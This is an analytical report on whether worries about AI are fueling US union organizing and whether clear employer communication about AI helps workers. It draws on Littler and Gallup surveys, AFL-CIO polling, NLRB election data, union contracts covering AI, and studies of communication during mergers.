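In its 2025 labor survey, Littler asked employers that had faced union organizing in the previous two years what reasons workers had given for supporting it. Apart from pay and benefits, 38% cited work-life balance, 31% a desire for input into business decisions, 29% job security and 27% paid time off or leave policies. Fewer than 10% cited AI integration. The figure must be 7% or less, because employers without recent organizing chose AI more often, at 7%. About 190 respondents had faced organizing, so at most about 13 said that workers had brought up AI.

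These employers were reporting other people's motives, and workers who want a union have little reason to explain themselves to management. A manager may have picked up the reasons from leaflets or supervisors. The categories also overlap. An insurance clerk who thinks software will replace her would probably talk about job security, and a nurse who wants a say in which AI tools the hospital buys would probably talk about input into decisions. Littler suggests that worries about AI may eventually turn into demands for job security. Some of the 29% for job security may reflect fears about AI, but that category also covers outsourcing, closures and unfair dismissal.

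The answers are also fairly old. Some of the organizing took place in 2023, when few employers had introduced the AI tools that workers now worry about.

Only 15% of employers without recent organizing expected workers' desire for input to matter, about half the share among employers that had experienced organizing. This gap is probably more useful to an employer deciding whether to talk to workers about AI than the low figure for AI is. Workers may resent not being asked about the AI tools they will use, even if nobody's job is at risk. In the survey, 49% of respondents agreed that the growing number of Gen Z employees had increased the desire for input into strategic decisions, but only 24% agreed that it had increased interest in union representation.

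None of this conflicts with the 87% from 2026, because Littler asked what motivates workers in 2025 and what unions would try in 2026. The question format may also have widened the gap, since respondents in 2025 picked factors from a list and many may have passed over AI for more familiar ones. Colletta's headline that AI "is fueling union interest" presents employers' prediction about unions as a finding about workers.

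### What unions say and whom workers trust

The AFL-CIO, a federation of 65 unions, held its national convention in Minneapolis in June 2026. According to Axios' *Unions prepare for battle over AI in 2028 elections* (2026), much of the conversation there was about AI, and union leaders called on politicians to regulate it. The leaders also saw opportunities for their members to build data centers.

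The federation had already polled people in May on its Workers First Initiative on AI, a set of principles for using AI at work. The AFL-CIO's *New Polling*, the press release on the results, reports that more than 90% of working people favored job and privacy protections from AI. Digital Watch's *Workers demand human oversight as AI reshapes workplaces in USA* gives the sample as 1,588 people and adds that more than 90% supported human oversight of employment decisions.

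Respondents could support such protections without giving anything up. Fewer would probably have agreed if the question had mentioned a possible drawback, such as slower hiring or a less competitive employer. The results on disclosure are more informative about employers. Only 7% of those currently working said their employer had disclosed how or when AI was monitoring their work, 70% said it had not, and 94% thought workers should know. The AFL-CIO calls this a 10-to-1 gap between what workers expect and what employers tell them, but 10 to 1 is the ratio of workers who said their employer had not disclosed this to those who said it had. Some of the 70% may work for employers that don't use AI to monitor anyone and so have nothing to disclose.

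Respondents were more likely to trust unions than employers or either political party to protect workers from AI's harms. The AFL-CIO also reports that unions were the only institution with positive net trust, at +26 points (the share who trusted them minus the share who did not). Among independents, employers came second, ahead of both parties.

The AFL-CIO has an interest in these findings, and it presented them as a message to candidates before the 2026 midterm elections. The poll supports the employers' prediction that unions will talk about AI, and suggests that people will listen sympathetically. But it doesn't measure how many people would join a union, and a worker can trust unions and want Congress to regulate AI without wanting to join a union or start one at her own workplace.

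The Economic Policy Institute's *2026 Labor Day Fact Sheet*, from a think tank that supports unions, reports that 43% of nonunion workers would vote to unionize their workplace if they had the opportunity. Most of Littler's nonunion respondents in 2025 thought that fewer than 30% of their own workers would sign a union card. But voting yes in a hypothetical election is easier than signing a card at work, and the 43% includes people who want a union for any reason, not only fear of AI.

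### Public support has barely followed the fear of AI

Gallup's polls give little indication that AI has changed Americans' attitudes to unions. In August 2026, 71% approved of unions, the same share as in August 2022, three months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Approval has stayed between 67% and 71% for six years. Over roughly the same period, the share of workers who feared that technology would make their jobs obsolete rose from no more than 17% to 27%.

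Approval rose by three points in the past year and fear by seven, but the rise in approval is within Gallup's margin of error. Other events could also have pushed approval down while AI pushed it up.

The share of Americans who want unions to have more influence rose from 25% in 2009 to 43% in 2023 and a record 47% in 2026. Most of that growth came before generative AI reached many workplaces, and the four-point rise since 2023 could be due to chance.

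Some groups that are more afraid of AI are also more supportive of unions, but others are not. Younger workers fear obsolescence more than older ones, and Gallup found that 77% of adults aged 18 to 34 approve of unions, compared with 67% of those aged 55 and over. Workers in low-income households were the most afraid of obsolescence in 2023, but in 2026 people with household incomes below $50,000 were slightly less likely to approve of unions (68%) than those with $100,000 or more (73%). Approval differs far more by party than by age or income, at 89% among Democrats and 52% among Republicans.

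Gallup asked about both subjects in the same August 2026 interviews, but its published tables don't break down approval of unions by workers' fear of technology.

### Petitions and elections have fallen

If fear of AI were driving many workers to organize, one might expect more petitions for union elections. According to the NLRB, the number of petitions doubled between the 2021 and 2024 fiscal years, which end in September. *Three Takeaways from the NLRB’s FY 2025 Petition Statistics* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that union petitions then fell to 2,100 in fiscal 2025, the fewest since 2022.

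Union elections also fell. *Trending down union elections fall off for first time in years* (2026), a note by the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, discusses Bloomberg Law's count for calendar year 2025. The Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, made its own count from the cases the NLRB certified. The most detailed figures for the first half of 2026 are in *Q2 2026 NLRB Data* (2026) by LRI, a consultancy that serves employers.

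| Period | What the source counted | Number | Change from a year earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Elections (Barnes & Thornburg) | 1,372 | −29% |
| 2025 | Elections (Center for American Progress) | 1,498 | −30% |
| 2025 | Workers who gained a union through elections (Barnes & Thornburg) | 65,542 | nearly −40% |
| First half of 2026 | Union petitions (LRI) | 1,024 | −7% |
| First half of 2026 | Workers covered by those petitions (LRI) | 51,337 | −19% |
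| First half of 2026 | Workers who gained a union through elections (LRI) | 35,627 | −9% |

The decline slowed in 2026, when the number of elections on union petitions was only 3% lower than a year earlier. Unions won 78% of the elections they entered in the first half of 2026 and 81.9% in fiscal 2025. A high win rate is weak evidence of how many workers want a union, because unions can choose to petition only where they expect to win. They have also been organizing smaller groups. A third of the petitions in early 2026 were for groups of 10 workers or fewer.

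Politics is a more likely cause of the fall in petitions than a loss of interest in unions. The Center for American Progress blames the Trump administration's policies and notes that the NLRB had no quorum for 345 days in 2025. Regional offices can still hold elections without a quorum, but an employer's appeal can leave the result unresolved, which makes petitioning less attractive. The board was deciding cases again by February 2026, and petitions kept falling, though more slowly.

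Some workers now avoid the National Labor Relations Board because it has a quorum. OnLabor's *Stanford RAs Withdraw Their Union Petition Amid Threat to Columbia* (December 2026) described student workers who gave up their petition. The board's new Republican majority might have used such a case to overturn the 2016 Columbia ruling, which lets student workers at private universities bargain collectively.

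Petition counts also leave out much union organizing. In Littler's 2025 survey, 13% of employers without a fully unionized workforce had seen a petition in the previous two years, and almost as many, 12%, had seen organizing that never led to one. Employers can also recognize a union voluntarily, as the Economic Policy Institute's *Tracking National Labor Relations Board actions through its administrative data* points out, and those unions don't appear in the election figures.

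The larger difficulty is that a petition lists the employer and the group of workers but not the workers' reasons, so the pattern of petitions is only a rough clue. The Teamsters, best known for representing truck drivers and warehouse workers, filed 224 of the 1,024 petitions in the first half of 2026, and healthcare and social assistance had the most elections. Neither trucking nor healthcare is among the fields where Goldman Sachs sees AI holding down employment, though truck drivers may well worry about self-driving trucks.

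*Unions Reach Decades-High Approval Rating* (2026), from Fisher Phillips, another law firm that represents employers, lists the conditions that its lawyers think lead to most union organizing. They include pay that lags behind the cost of living, unpredictable schedules and inconsistent supervisors. AI is not on the list, but a lack of transparency about operational changes is, and so is the lack of a meaningful channel for input on decisions that affect daily work. An employer that brought in AI without explanation would create both conditions.

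### Why fear might not lead to a union

Someone who fears for her job has a reason to want a union, which could negotiate over layoffs, but she also has a reason to avoid drawing attention to herself. Firing workers for organizing is illegal, but a worker who expects job cuts may not want to risk her employer breaking the law. She may also doubt that a union could do much, since a strike is a weaker threat if the company thinks software can do the work. These motives probably balance differently at a hospital that can't operate without its nurses than at a call center that is already testing a chatbot.

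Using AI doesn't necessarily make people more afraid of it. *Rage Against the Machine?* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2024) reports an online experiment with 1,041 working-age adults in the UK, some of whom used generative AI during it. Compared with the others, those who used it did not feel more at risk and viewed the technology more positively, but they still expressed more support for progressive social policy.

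The experiment measured views on policy, not unions, and a short encounter with a chatbot is very different from a manager announcing that it will do half of a team's work. But the results cast doubt on the idea that AI makes workers want protection simply by frightening them, because people wanted more protection without feeling more fear. If support for unions works similarly, an employer that calmed its workers' fears might not reduce their interest in a union by much.

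### What unions have won on AI

A strike over AI is easier to identify than an organizing drive over it, because the union states its demands. SAG-AFTRA, the performers' union, struck against major video game companies from July 2024 to June 2025, and AI was the main issue the two sides could not settle. The contract that members ratified in July 2025 requires companies to get a performer's consent before making a digital replica of their voice or movements, and to disclose how they will use the replica. Performers can suspend that consent during a strike, which stops companies from generating new material with their replicas.

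These performers already had a union, so their strike is good evidence that AI can move union members to act, but weaker evidence about whether it leads other workers to join.

The contract at ZeniMax, Microsoft's group of video game studios, is closer to what an ordinary office worker might want. About 300 quality assurance testers ratified it in June 2025. ZeniMax must notify the union when its use of AI may affect members' work, and bargain over the effects if asked. Federal law already requires bargaining over many such effects, so the main gain is that the company has to raise the subject first. Most employers in Littler's 2026 survey did not report doing that consistently. Microsoft had voluntarily recognized the union in January 2023, so the testers waited almost two and a half years for their contract.

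Dockworkers on the East and Gulf Coasts have a much stronger limit on replacement. Their contract, ratified in February 2025, keeps a ban on fully automated port equipment until 2030, whether or not the equipment uses AI. Few other workers could expect the same, because few have the leverage of dockworkers, who can close ports from Maine to Texas within hours by striking.

Journalists at Politico have tested whether their union can enforce its contract terms on AI. The contract requires Politico to give them 60 days' notice of AI that would significantly change their duties, and to have human oversight when it uses AI to gather news. In November 2025 an arbitrator ruled that Politico had broken these terms when it introduced two AI products.

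Unions have also won limits on surveillance, according to *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI*, which the Economic Policy Institute published with the AFL-CIO Tech Institute and two other groups on November 30, 2026. Such examples show what bargaining can achieve but not how often it succeeds, because unions publicize their successes and contracts that never mention AI attract no attention.

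### Talking directly or bargaining

Littler and the unions both believe that workers want to be heard and that many employers don't listen well enough. They disagree about whether an employer can fix this without a union.

Littler argues that workers mostly want a voice and that a union is an expensive way to get one. Niedecken argued in 2025 that nearly every big union campaign promises employees more of a voice, but that most employees would rather not pay dues or accept the other drawbacks of representation. Levine similarly said that most workers would still rather deal directly with their employer, as long as it treats engagement as a real priority and doesn't just talk about it. Littler's 2026 report says that engagement initiatives can reduce labor relations risk.

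An employer that never discusses AI with worried staff hardly meets Levine's condition of making engagement on the subject a priority, so by Littler's reasoning, many of its survey respondents have given unions an opportunity to organize.

Littler's surveys also don't show that engaging with workers keeps unions away. In 2025, very large employers were more likely than others to have employee voice programs and far more likely to have faced organizing. The programs probably didn't cause the organizing, since unions have good reasons to target large companies and some employers start such programs in response to a union drive. A fair test would compare similar employers with and without the programs, but Littler has not published such a comparison.

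The unions' case depends on the protection a contract gives workers when an employer changes its mind. Suppose a company sincerely tells its staff in January that AI will not cost anyone a job this year, then cuts 40 jobs in September. Without a union, the staff can complain or look for other work, but they will rarely have a legal claim. If a union contract contained the same promise, the union could take the company to arbitration. The Economic Policy Institute also argues that workers are best placed to identify how AI affects their jobs, and that unions give them the power to act on what they know. It wants Congress to strengthen bargaining rights through bills such as the PRO Act, which would make it easier to form a union.

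This argument is strongest for clauses that restrict what the employer may do, like the dockworkers' ban. Many AI clauses, including ZeniMax's, mainly guarantee notice and negotiation, and the employer can usually go ahead if the two sides still don't agree. An employer without a union could voluntarily give the same notice and listen just as carefully, but its workers would have no way to make it continue when it was short of money, which is when they would need the notice most.

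## Does talking to workers help?

Honest, detailed communication probably makes a disruptive change less stressful for workers and helps employers keep their trust. The best evidence is an experiment, published in 1991, at two factories during a merger, and it applies to AI only by analogy. The evidence on AI comes mainly from surveys. Workers who report a clear AI plan tend to be more engaged, but most of that advantage disappears when a researcher follows the same people over time.

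### An experiment during a merger

In *Communication with employees following a merger*, Schweiger and DeNisi (2008, first published in 1991) studied employees of a US manufacturer that had just announced a merger. Employees at one plant received a "realistic merger preview", while those at another received only limited information. The name echoes realistic job previews, in which an employer tells applicants about the bad sides of a job as well as the good. The merger preview was a continuing program that included a newsletter, a telephone hotline for questions and regular meetings with managers.

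Schweiger and DeNisi collected data four times, starting before the announcement. Their measures included uncertainty, stress, job satisfaction, commitment to the company and trust in it. They found that the preview reduced the merger's harmful effects and that the benefits lasted until the end of the study. Some measures returned to roughly their level before the announcement.

The result is more convincing because the researchers also surveyed employees before the preview, which let them compare how the two plants changed. If they had surveyed employees only afterward, the informed plant might have looked better just because it had always been a happier place to work. The plants also belonged to the same company and faced the same merger.

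But the study compared only two plants. If a popular supervisor had quit at the uninformed plant, or the merger had threatened more jobs there, morale could have fallen further for reasons unrelated to communication. Surveying more people at each plant would not solve this, because everyone at a plant is affected by the same local events. A stronger test would need dozens of plants, with the preview given to a randomly chosen group of them.

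A merger also differs from the introduction of AI. Managers usually know within months which plants and departments they will combine, so they can give more precise answers over time. A company may keep buying new AI tools for years, and each one could change the answer it gave about the last. In Littler's March survey, half of employers were still reassessing job responsibilities or only considering it. Those employers could copy the newsletter and the meetings, but would often have less to tell workers.

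In *Managing Uncertainty during a Corporate Acquisition*, a later study with similar findings, Kramer, Dougherty and Pierce (2004) surveyed pilots at an acquired airline three times. They concluded that communication helped reduce the pilots' uncertainty and predicted how they felt about the acquisition. The number of respondents fell from 140 to 104, which could have skewed the later results if the unhappiest pilots stopped responding.

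### Why information might reduce stress

When a company signals a big change, workers try to figure out what it means for them. A billing clerk who can't tell whether her job will survive doesn't know whether to retrain, look for other work or do nothing. *Is Communication Always Helpful?* (Genkova and Gehr, 2016) cites Schweiger and DeNisi's conclusion that this uncertainty causes more stress than the change itself. It can also make employees feel they have lost control and management has abandoned them, which damages trust.

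Information reduces the uncertainty. If the company tells the clerk that it will automate billing questions in March and review the rest of her work in the summer, she can start to plan, even if she dislikes the news.

Giving her a say in the decision could help more. She might persuade the company to automate the task she finds most tedious and leave her the one customers value, which would give her some control over her job. She might also accept a decision she disagreed with, because people judge a decision's fairness partly by how it was made and how those affected were treated.

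Genkova and Gehr tested part of this reasoning in a survey of 149 people whose organization had been through a merger. Those who rated the communication more highly felt less uncertain. But the researchers surveyed them only once, so feeling uncertain could instead have led people to rate the communication lower.

Managers in Genkova and Gehr's survey felt more involved than other employees, with an average score of 3.4 against 2.9. The two groups did not differ significantly in how honest they thought the communication was. In Edelman's survey, by contrast, executives were far more likely than junior staff to say management told the truth. But only 23 managers answered Genkova and Gehr's questions, too few to rule out a similar gap.

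### When talking makes things worse

Honest information can increase uncertainty if it is incomplete. Suppose each of 200 customer support workers thinks she has a 10% chance of losing her job to AI. The company then announces that it will cut 70 jobs, without saying whose. A reasonable worker would now put her risk at 35%. She is more frightened and also less certain of the outcome, because 35% is closer to even odds than 10%. If the company says a month later which teams it will cut, 130 people can relax and 70 can start looking for work.

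The first announcement might still be worth making, because it gives all 200 workers an extra month to prepare. But it won't calm people, and if the employer never follows it with details, staff will know less about their own prospects than they could.

Workers also tend to read a lot into what managers say during a change. In *Trust relations in management of change*, Sørensen, Hasle and Pejtersen (2011) studied two Danish manufacturers going through major changes and found that uncertainty led employees to scrutinize management intensely. A vague phrase such as "we're exploring efficiencies" makes it easy for workers to assume the worst.

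A company can lose trust by breaking a promise, or by keeping it in a way that seems underhanded. *The development of trust and distrust in a merger* draws on two rounds of interviews with six employees who kept their jobs. For them to trust the organization, what it did had to be consistent with how it did it. Six people are too few to show how common this reaction is, but something similar could happen with AI. A company might promise no layoffs and then set productivity targets so high that people quit. Few of the remaining staff would believe its next promise, even though it had kept this one.

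The person delivering the message may also be a problem. Genkova and Gehr describe how senior executives expect middle managers to reassure staff while those managers worry about their own careers. Under that pressure, some become more authoritarian and share less information. AI could put supervisors in the same position, particularly if the company hopes software will take over scheduling and reporting. An employer that wants supervisors to discuss AI with their teams should probably first tell the supervisors what it means for them.

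According to earlier research that Genkova and Gehr cite, bad communication can do more harm than the change itself. They add that researchers have rarely studied what makes communication during a merger good or bad. Angwin, Mellahi and colleagues (2014) point to earlier work suggesting that different types of communication may affect employees' commitment quite differently, despite the common rule of thumb that more is better. So an employer can't assume that sending more emails about AI will help.

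### Does a clear AI plan make workers more engaged?

Gallup's *Employee Engagement Remains Flat as AI Adoption Accelerates* reports that engagement is much higher among workers whose employers explain AI well. Gallup defines engagement as employees' involvement in and enthusiasm for their work and workplace. In the first half of 2026, engagement was 15 percentage points higher among employees whose organizations provided a clear plan for AI than among those whose organizations didn't. Among employees whose managers actively supported their team's use of AI, 48% were engaged, compared with 30% of the rest.

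These gaps don't show that explaining AI makes people more engaged. A company with good managers is more likely to explain its AI plans, but also to pay fairly, train people properly and listen to complaints, so its staff would probably be more engaged even if it had never mentioned AI. Gallup notes that some of the higher engagement at organizations using AI may come from their industries, such as technology and finance.

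*The Organizational Transmission of AI* (2026), by Gallup researcher Makridis, went further in separating these explanations. It used Gallup surveys of 33,743 US workers between 2023 and early 2026, many of whom answered more than once. Among workers who reported a clear AI plan, those who used AI at least a few times a week were about 0.2 standard deviations more engaged than those who used it rarely or never, roughly the difference between an average worker and one more engaged than 58% of the workforce. The two groups were about equally engaged among workers who reported no clear plan.

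Makridis then compared workers with themselves at different times, which removes the effect of any personal trait that stays the same, such as general optimism. The additional engagement that frequent AI users had under a clear plan fell 70%, from 0.213 to 0.064 standard deviations. The corresponding differences in burnout and job satisfaction became too small to distinguish from zero.

| Outcome | How much better frequent AI use looks with a clear plan, comparing different workers | The same, comparing workers with themselves |
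|---|---|---|
| Engagement | 0.213 higher | 0.064 higher |
| Burnout | 0.074 lower | Indistinguishable from zero |
| Job satisfaction | 0.144 higher | Indistinguishable from zero |

A clear plan also went with a small increase in engagement (0.046 standard deviations) among people who rarely or never used AI. If we add the two estimates, a frequent user whose employer communicates a clear plan would become about 0.11 standard deviations more engaged, enough to move an average worker from the 50th to the 54th percentile. The benefit is modest, but communicating a plan takes few resources.

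Even these estimates could be too high. A new boss might bring in a clear AI plan and also treat people better, and a worker in a good mood may rate everything in a questionnaire higher. The two measures also overlap. Makridis's engagement score combines four statements, including "I know what is expected of me at work" and "At work, my opinions seem to count". A worker whose manager explains things well would probably agree with both, and would also be more likely to call the AI plan clear.

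Makridis found another sign of this overlap. Of the workplace practices in the study, recent feedback best predicted whether a worker reported a clear AI plan. Makridis suggests that employees infer the strategy from how their managers behave day to day, rather than from formal announcements. If so, a company with poor managers would gain little from publishing an AI strategy.

The results for people who changed employers are more favorable to clear plans. Among them, frequent AI use without a clear plan was associated with burnout 0.272 standard deviations higher, and a clear plan offset most of that increase. But this analysis used fewer than 4,000 observations, and someone who moves to a company with a clear AI plan may also have moved to a better company. Makridis does not claim that any of these results prove cause and effect.

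### Fear of losing one's job

Makridis, in *Using AI More Does Not Reassure Workers, Managers Do*, used the same Gallup surveys to study workers' fear that technology would eliminate their job within five years. Employees who strongly agreed that their organization cared about their wellbeing, or that people at work treated them with respect, were six to seven percentage points less likely to have this fear. The difference was concentrated among frequent AI users, who were also the most afraid.

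Makridis concludes that managers directly reduce fear when they explain the purpose of AI and let workers raise concerns. This is sensible advice, but the results are about respect and care, which a manager can show without mentioning AI. Workers at caring companies may also be less afraid because their jobs are safer.

Reducing fear would matter to employers if frightened workers performed worse or left. The same workers were 0.20 standard deviations less engaged when they feared for their jobs than when they did not, and 4.1 percentage points more likely to be actively looking for another job. Makridis notes that decades of research on job insecurity found similar links with lower satisfaction, lower commitment and a greater intention to leave, though most of it compared different people with each other.

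The effect of better communication on departures looks small. If a company of 1,000 people matched the national share of 19%, about 190 of them would fear losing their job to technology. If better communication halved that number, and fear caused the additional job searching, about four fewer people would be looking for work elsewhere (95 × 4.1%).

The same arithmetic is somewhat reassuring for employers who worry that talking about AI will drive away their best people. If an announcement frightened another 100 employees, about four more would start looking for another job. But an announcement of actual cuts could easily have a stronger effect, because workers who know their employer plans to eliminate jobs have more reason to leave than workers with a general worry about technology.

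### Willingness to use AI

Calming workers' fears may not lead them to use AI more. In Makridis's larger study, workers who thought technology would probably eliminate their job were 9 to 15 points more likely than others to use AI frequently. Frequent users may have a better idea of what AI can do, or may work in the jobs it suits best.

A clear plan was much more strongly linked to use. Workers who reported one were 27 percentage points more likely to use AI frequently, even after Makridis allowed for their age, education and views of their workplace. Part of the gap must have other causes, since daily users are more likely to have noticed the plan and companies that buy a lot of AI have more reason to write one. But it makes sense that people would use a tool more when they know what their employer allows.

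An experiment in *Barriers to AI Adoption* (Almog, 2025) suggests that workers also care about how using AI makes them look. Almog hired 450 US-based remote workers to sort images with the help of AI recommendations. Their chance of a contract extension depended on feedback from an HR evaluator. When the evaluator could see how much they relied on AI, workers followed its recommendations less often and performed worse.

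The workers knew the evaluator had been told to judge how accurate they would be on the same AI-assisted task, so they had little to gain by ignoring good advice. They still feared that relying heavily on AI would suggest they lacked confidence in their own judgment. Telling the evaluator about their strong record did not remove the effect.

Almog varied what the evaluator could see, not what an employer told workers about AI or their jobs, so the experiment doesn't directly test a message from management. But it suggests that a memo encouraging staff to use AI may achieve little if they think their boss will respect them less for using it. A manager who openly uses AI and praises good work done with it might be more convincing.

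### What Gallup measured in October 2026

Gallup reported in October 2026 that US employee engagement had fallen to 29%, dropping below 30% for the first time in 15 years. Harter stressed communication and support from managers in the report, but Gallup did not test whether poor communication about AI had caused the decline.

The local news report *U.S. employee engagement falls to 29%, lowest since 2011, Gallup finds* (2026) says that Gallup surveyed 21,648 adults online from August 5 to 19, choosing them from a panel it had recruited at random. Engagement was two points lower than in the second quarter. Forty-six percent of employees strongly agreed that they knew what their job required, down from 49% in the first half of the year, and 37% strongly agreed that someone at work cared about them, down from 40%. The margin of error for the full sample was about one point, so these declines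 are probably real.

The engagement figures could have many causes besides AI. According to TechSpot's *Americans are losing enthusiasm for their jobs* (2026), engagement was 26% when Gallup began measuring it in 2000 and stayed between 26% and 30% through 2013, years before ChatGPT was released. The latest fall was five points among fully remote workers, two among hybrid workers and about one among those on site.

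The strongest hint that AI was involved is that organizations using it lost much of their lead in employee engagement over other organizations. Between the second and third quarters, the lead shrank from five points to two among remote workers and from eight to two among hybrid workers. Employers may have introduced AI to people working from home without explaining it well. The mix of employers using AI may also have changed. If the first companies to adopt it were unusually well run, the lead would shrink as more ordinary companies joined them, even if no employer's communication got worse.

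In Gallup's other results, the share of employees who reported a clear AI plan barely changed between the second quarter and August, which doesn't suggest that employers had become worse at explaining their plans. But AI was spreading, so more people could still have been confused even though the share was steady.

Gallup advises employers to explain how AI applies to particular jobs and how they will evaluate the work, and to give managers more support, especially those with remote teams. It also recommends tracking AI's effects on productivity and engagement. This advice is unlikely to do harm, and the merger experiment gives some reason to expect that clearer information would help. But Gallup sells advice and training on managing people, so it stands to gain financially if employers conclude that they need better managers.

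### Which kinds of communication work?

The evidence is best for combining regular information with discussion, which is what Schweiger and DeNisi tested. Their preview included a newsletter, which is mostly one-way, and a hotline and meetings, which let employees ask questions. The plant received all three together, so the results can't show whether the newsletter alone would have worked.

| Approach | Example | Evidence |
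|---|---|---|
| One-way announcements | An email listing the tasks AI will take over | Part of the merger preview, but not tested alone |
| Two-way discussion | A monthly meeting where staff question the head of their department | Part of the merger preview, and consistent with Gallup's results on manager support |
| Consultation before a decision | Asking a team which tasks to automate before buying the software | Indirect, from research on what makes decisions seem fair |
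| Concrete commitments | Promising paid retraining, or no AI layoffs for a year | Mostly reasoning about incentives and trust |

Discussion probably adds something to written announcements. In a newsletter, managers can answer only the questions they expect, while a worker in a meeting can ask about her own job. Junior staff also told Edelman that they preferred to learn about major changes through conversations rather than emails. According to Genkova and Gehr, Schweiger and DeNisi concluded that the symbolic value of senior managers' personal effort matters at least as much as the exact content of their messages. But executives who answer questions on the spot may contradict one another, and they won't have time for everyone.

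Consultation can affect jobs directly, because it takes place while the employer can still change its mind. A support team might point out that its chatbot gives wrong answers about refunds, and persuade the company to keep people on those calls. Information given after the decision can only help workers cope with it. But consultation takes time, and if management has already chosen the software, asking for opinions could do more damage than a plain announcement, because employees would feel misled and resent the wasted time.

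A credible promise of no layoffs should reassure workers more than any explanation of the company's plans, because it removes the threat for as long as it lasts. It also costs the employer more, because the employer can't save money by laying people off if business turns bad. A promise of retraining is cheaper, but it's only useful if there are jobs to retrain for. Workers whose employer is shrinking every department might prefer severance pay.

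Whether workers believe a company's promise depends on its record, especially where no union contract makes the promise enforceable. Trust seems to matter for ordinary AI use as well. Makridis found that frequent AI users reported much larger productivity gains when they trusted their leaders, by 0.61 to 0.72 standard deviations, in comparisons of the same workers over time.

An employer that can't predict its staffing needs two years ahead could make a smaller promise it is confident it can keep. It might rule out AI-related layoffs for the next six months, commit to 90 days' notice after that, and set a date for the next update. Workers still wouldn't know whether their jobs were safe in the long run, but they would know how long they had before they needed to worry and when they would hear more.
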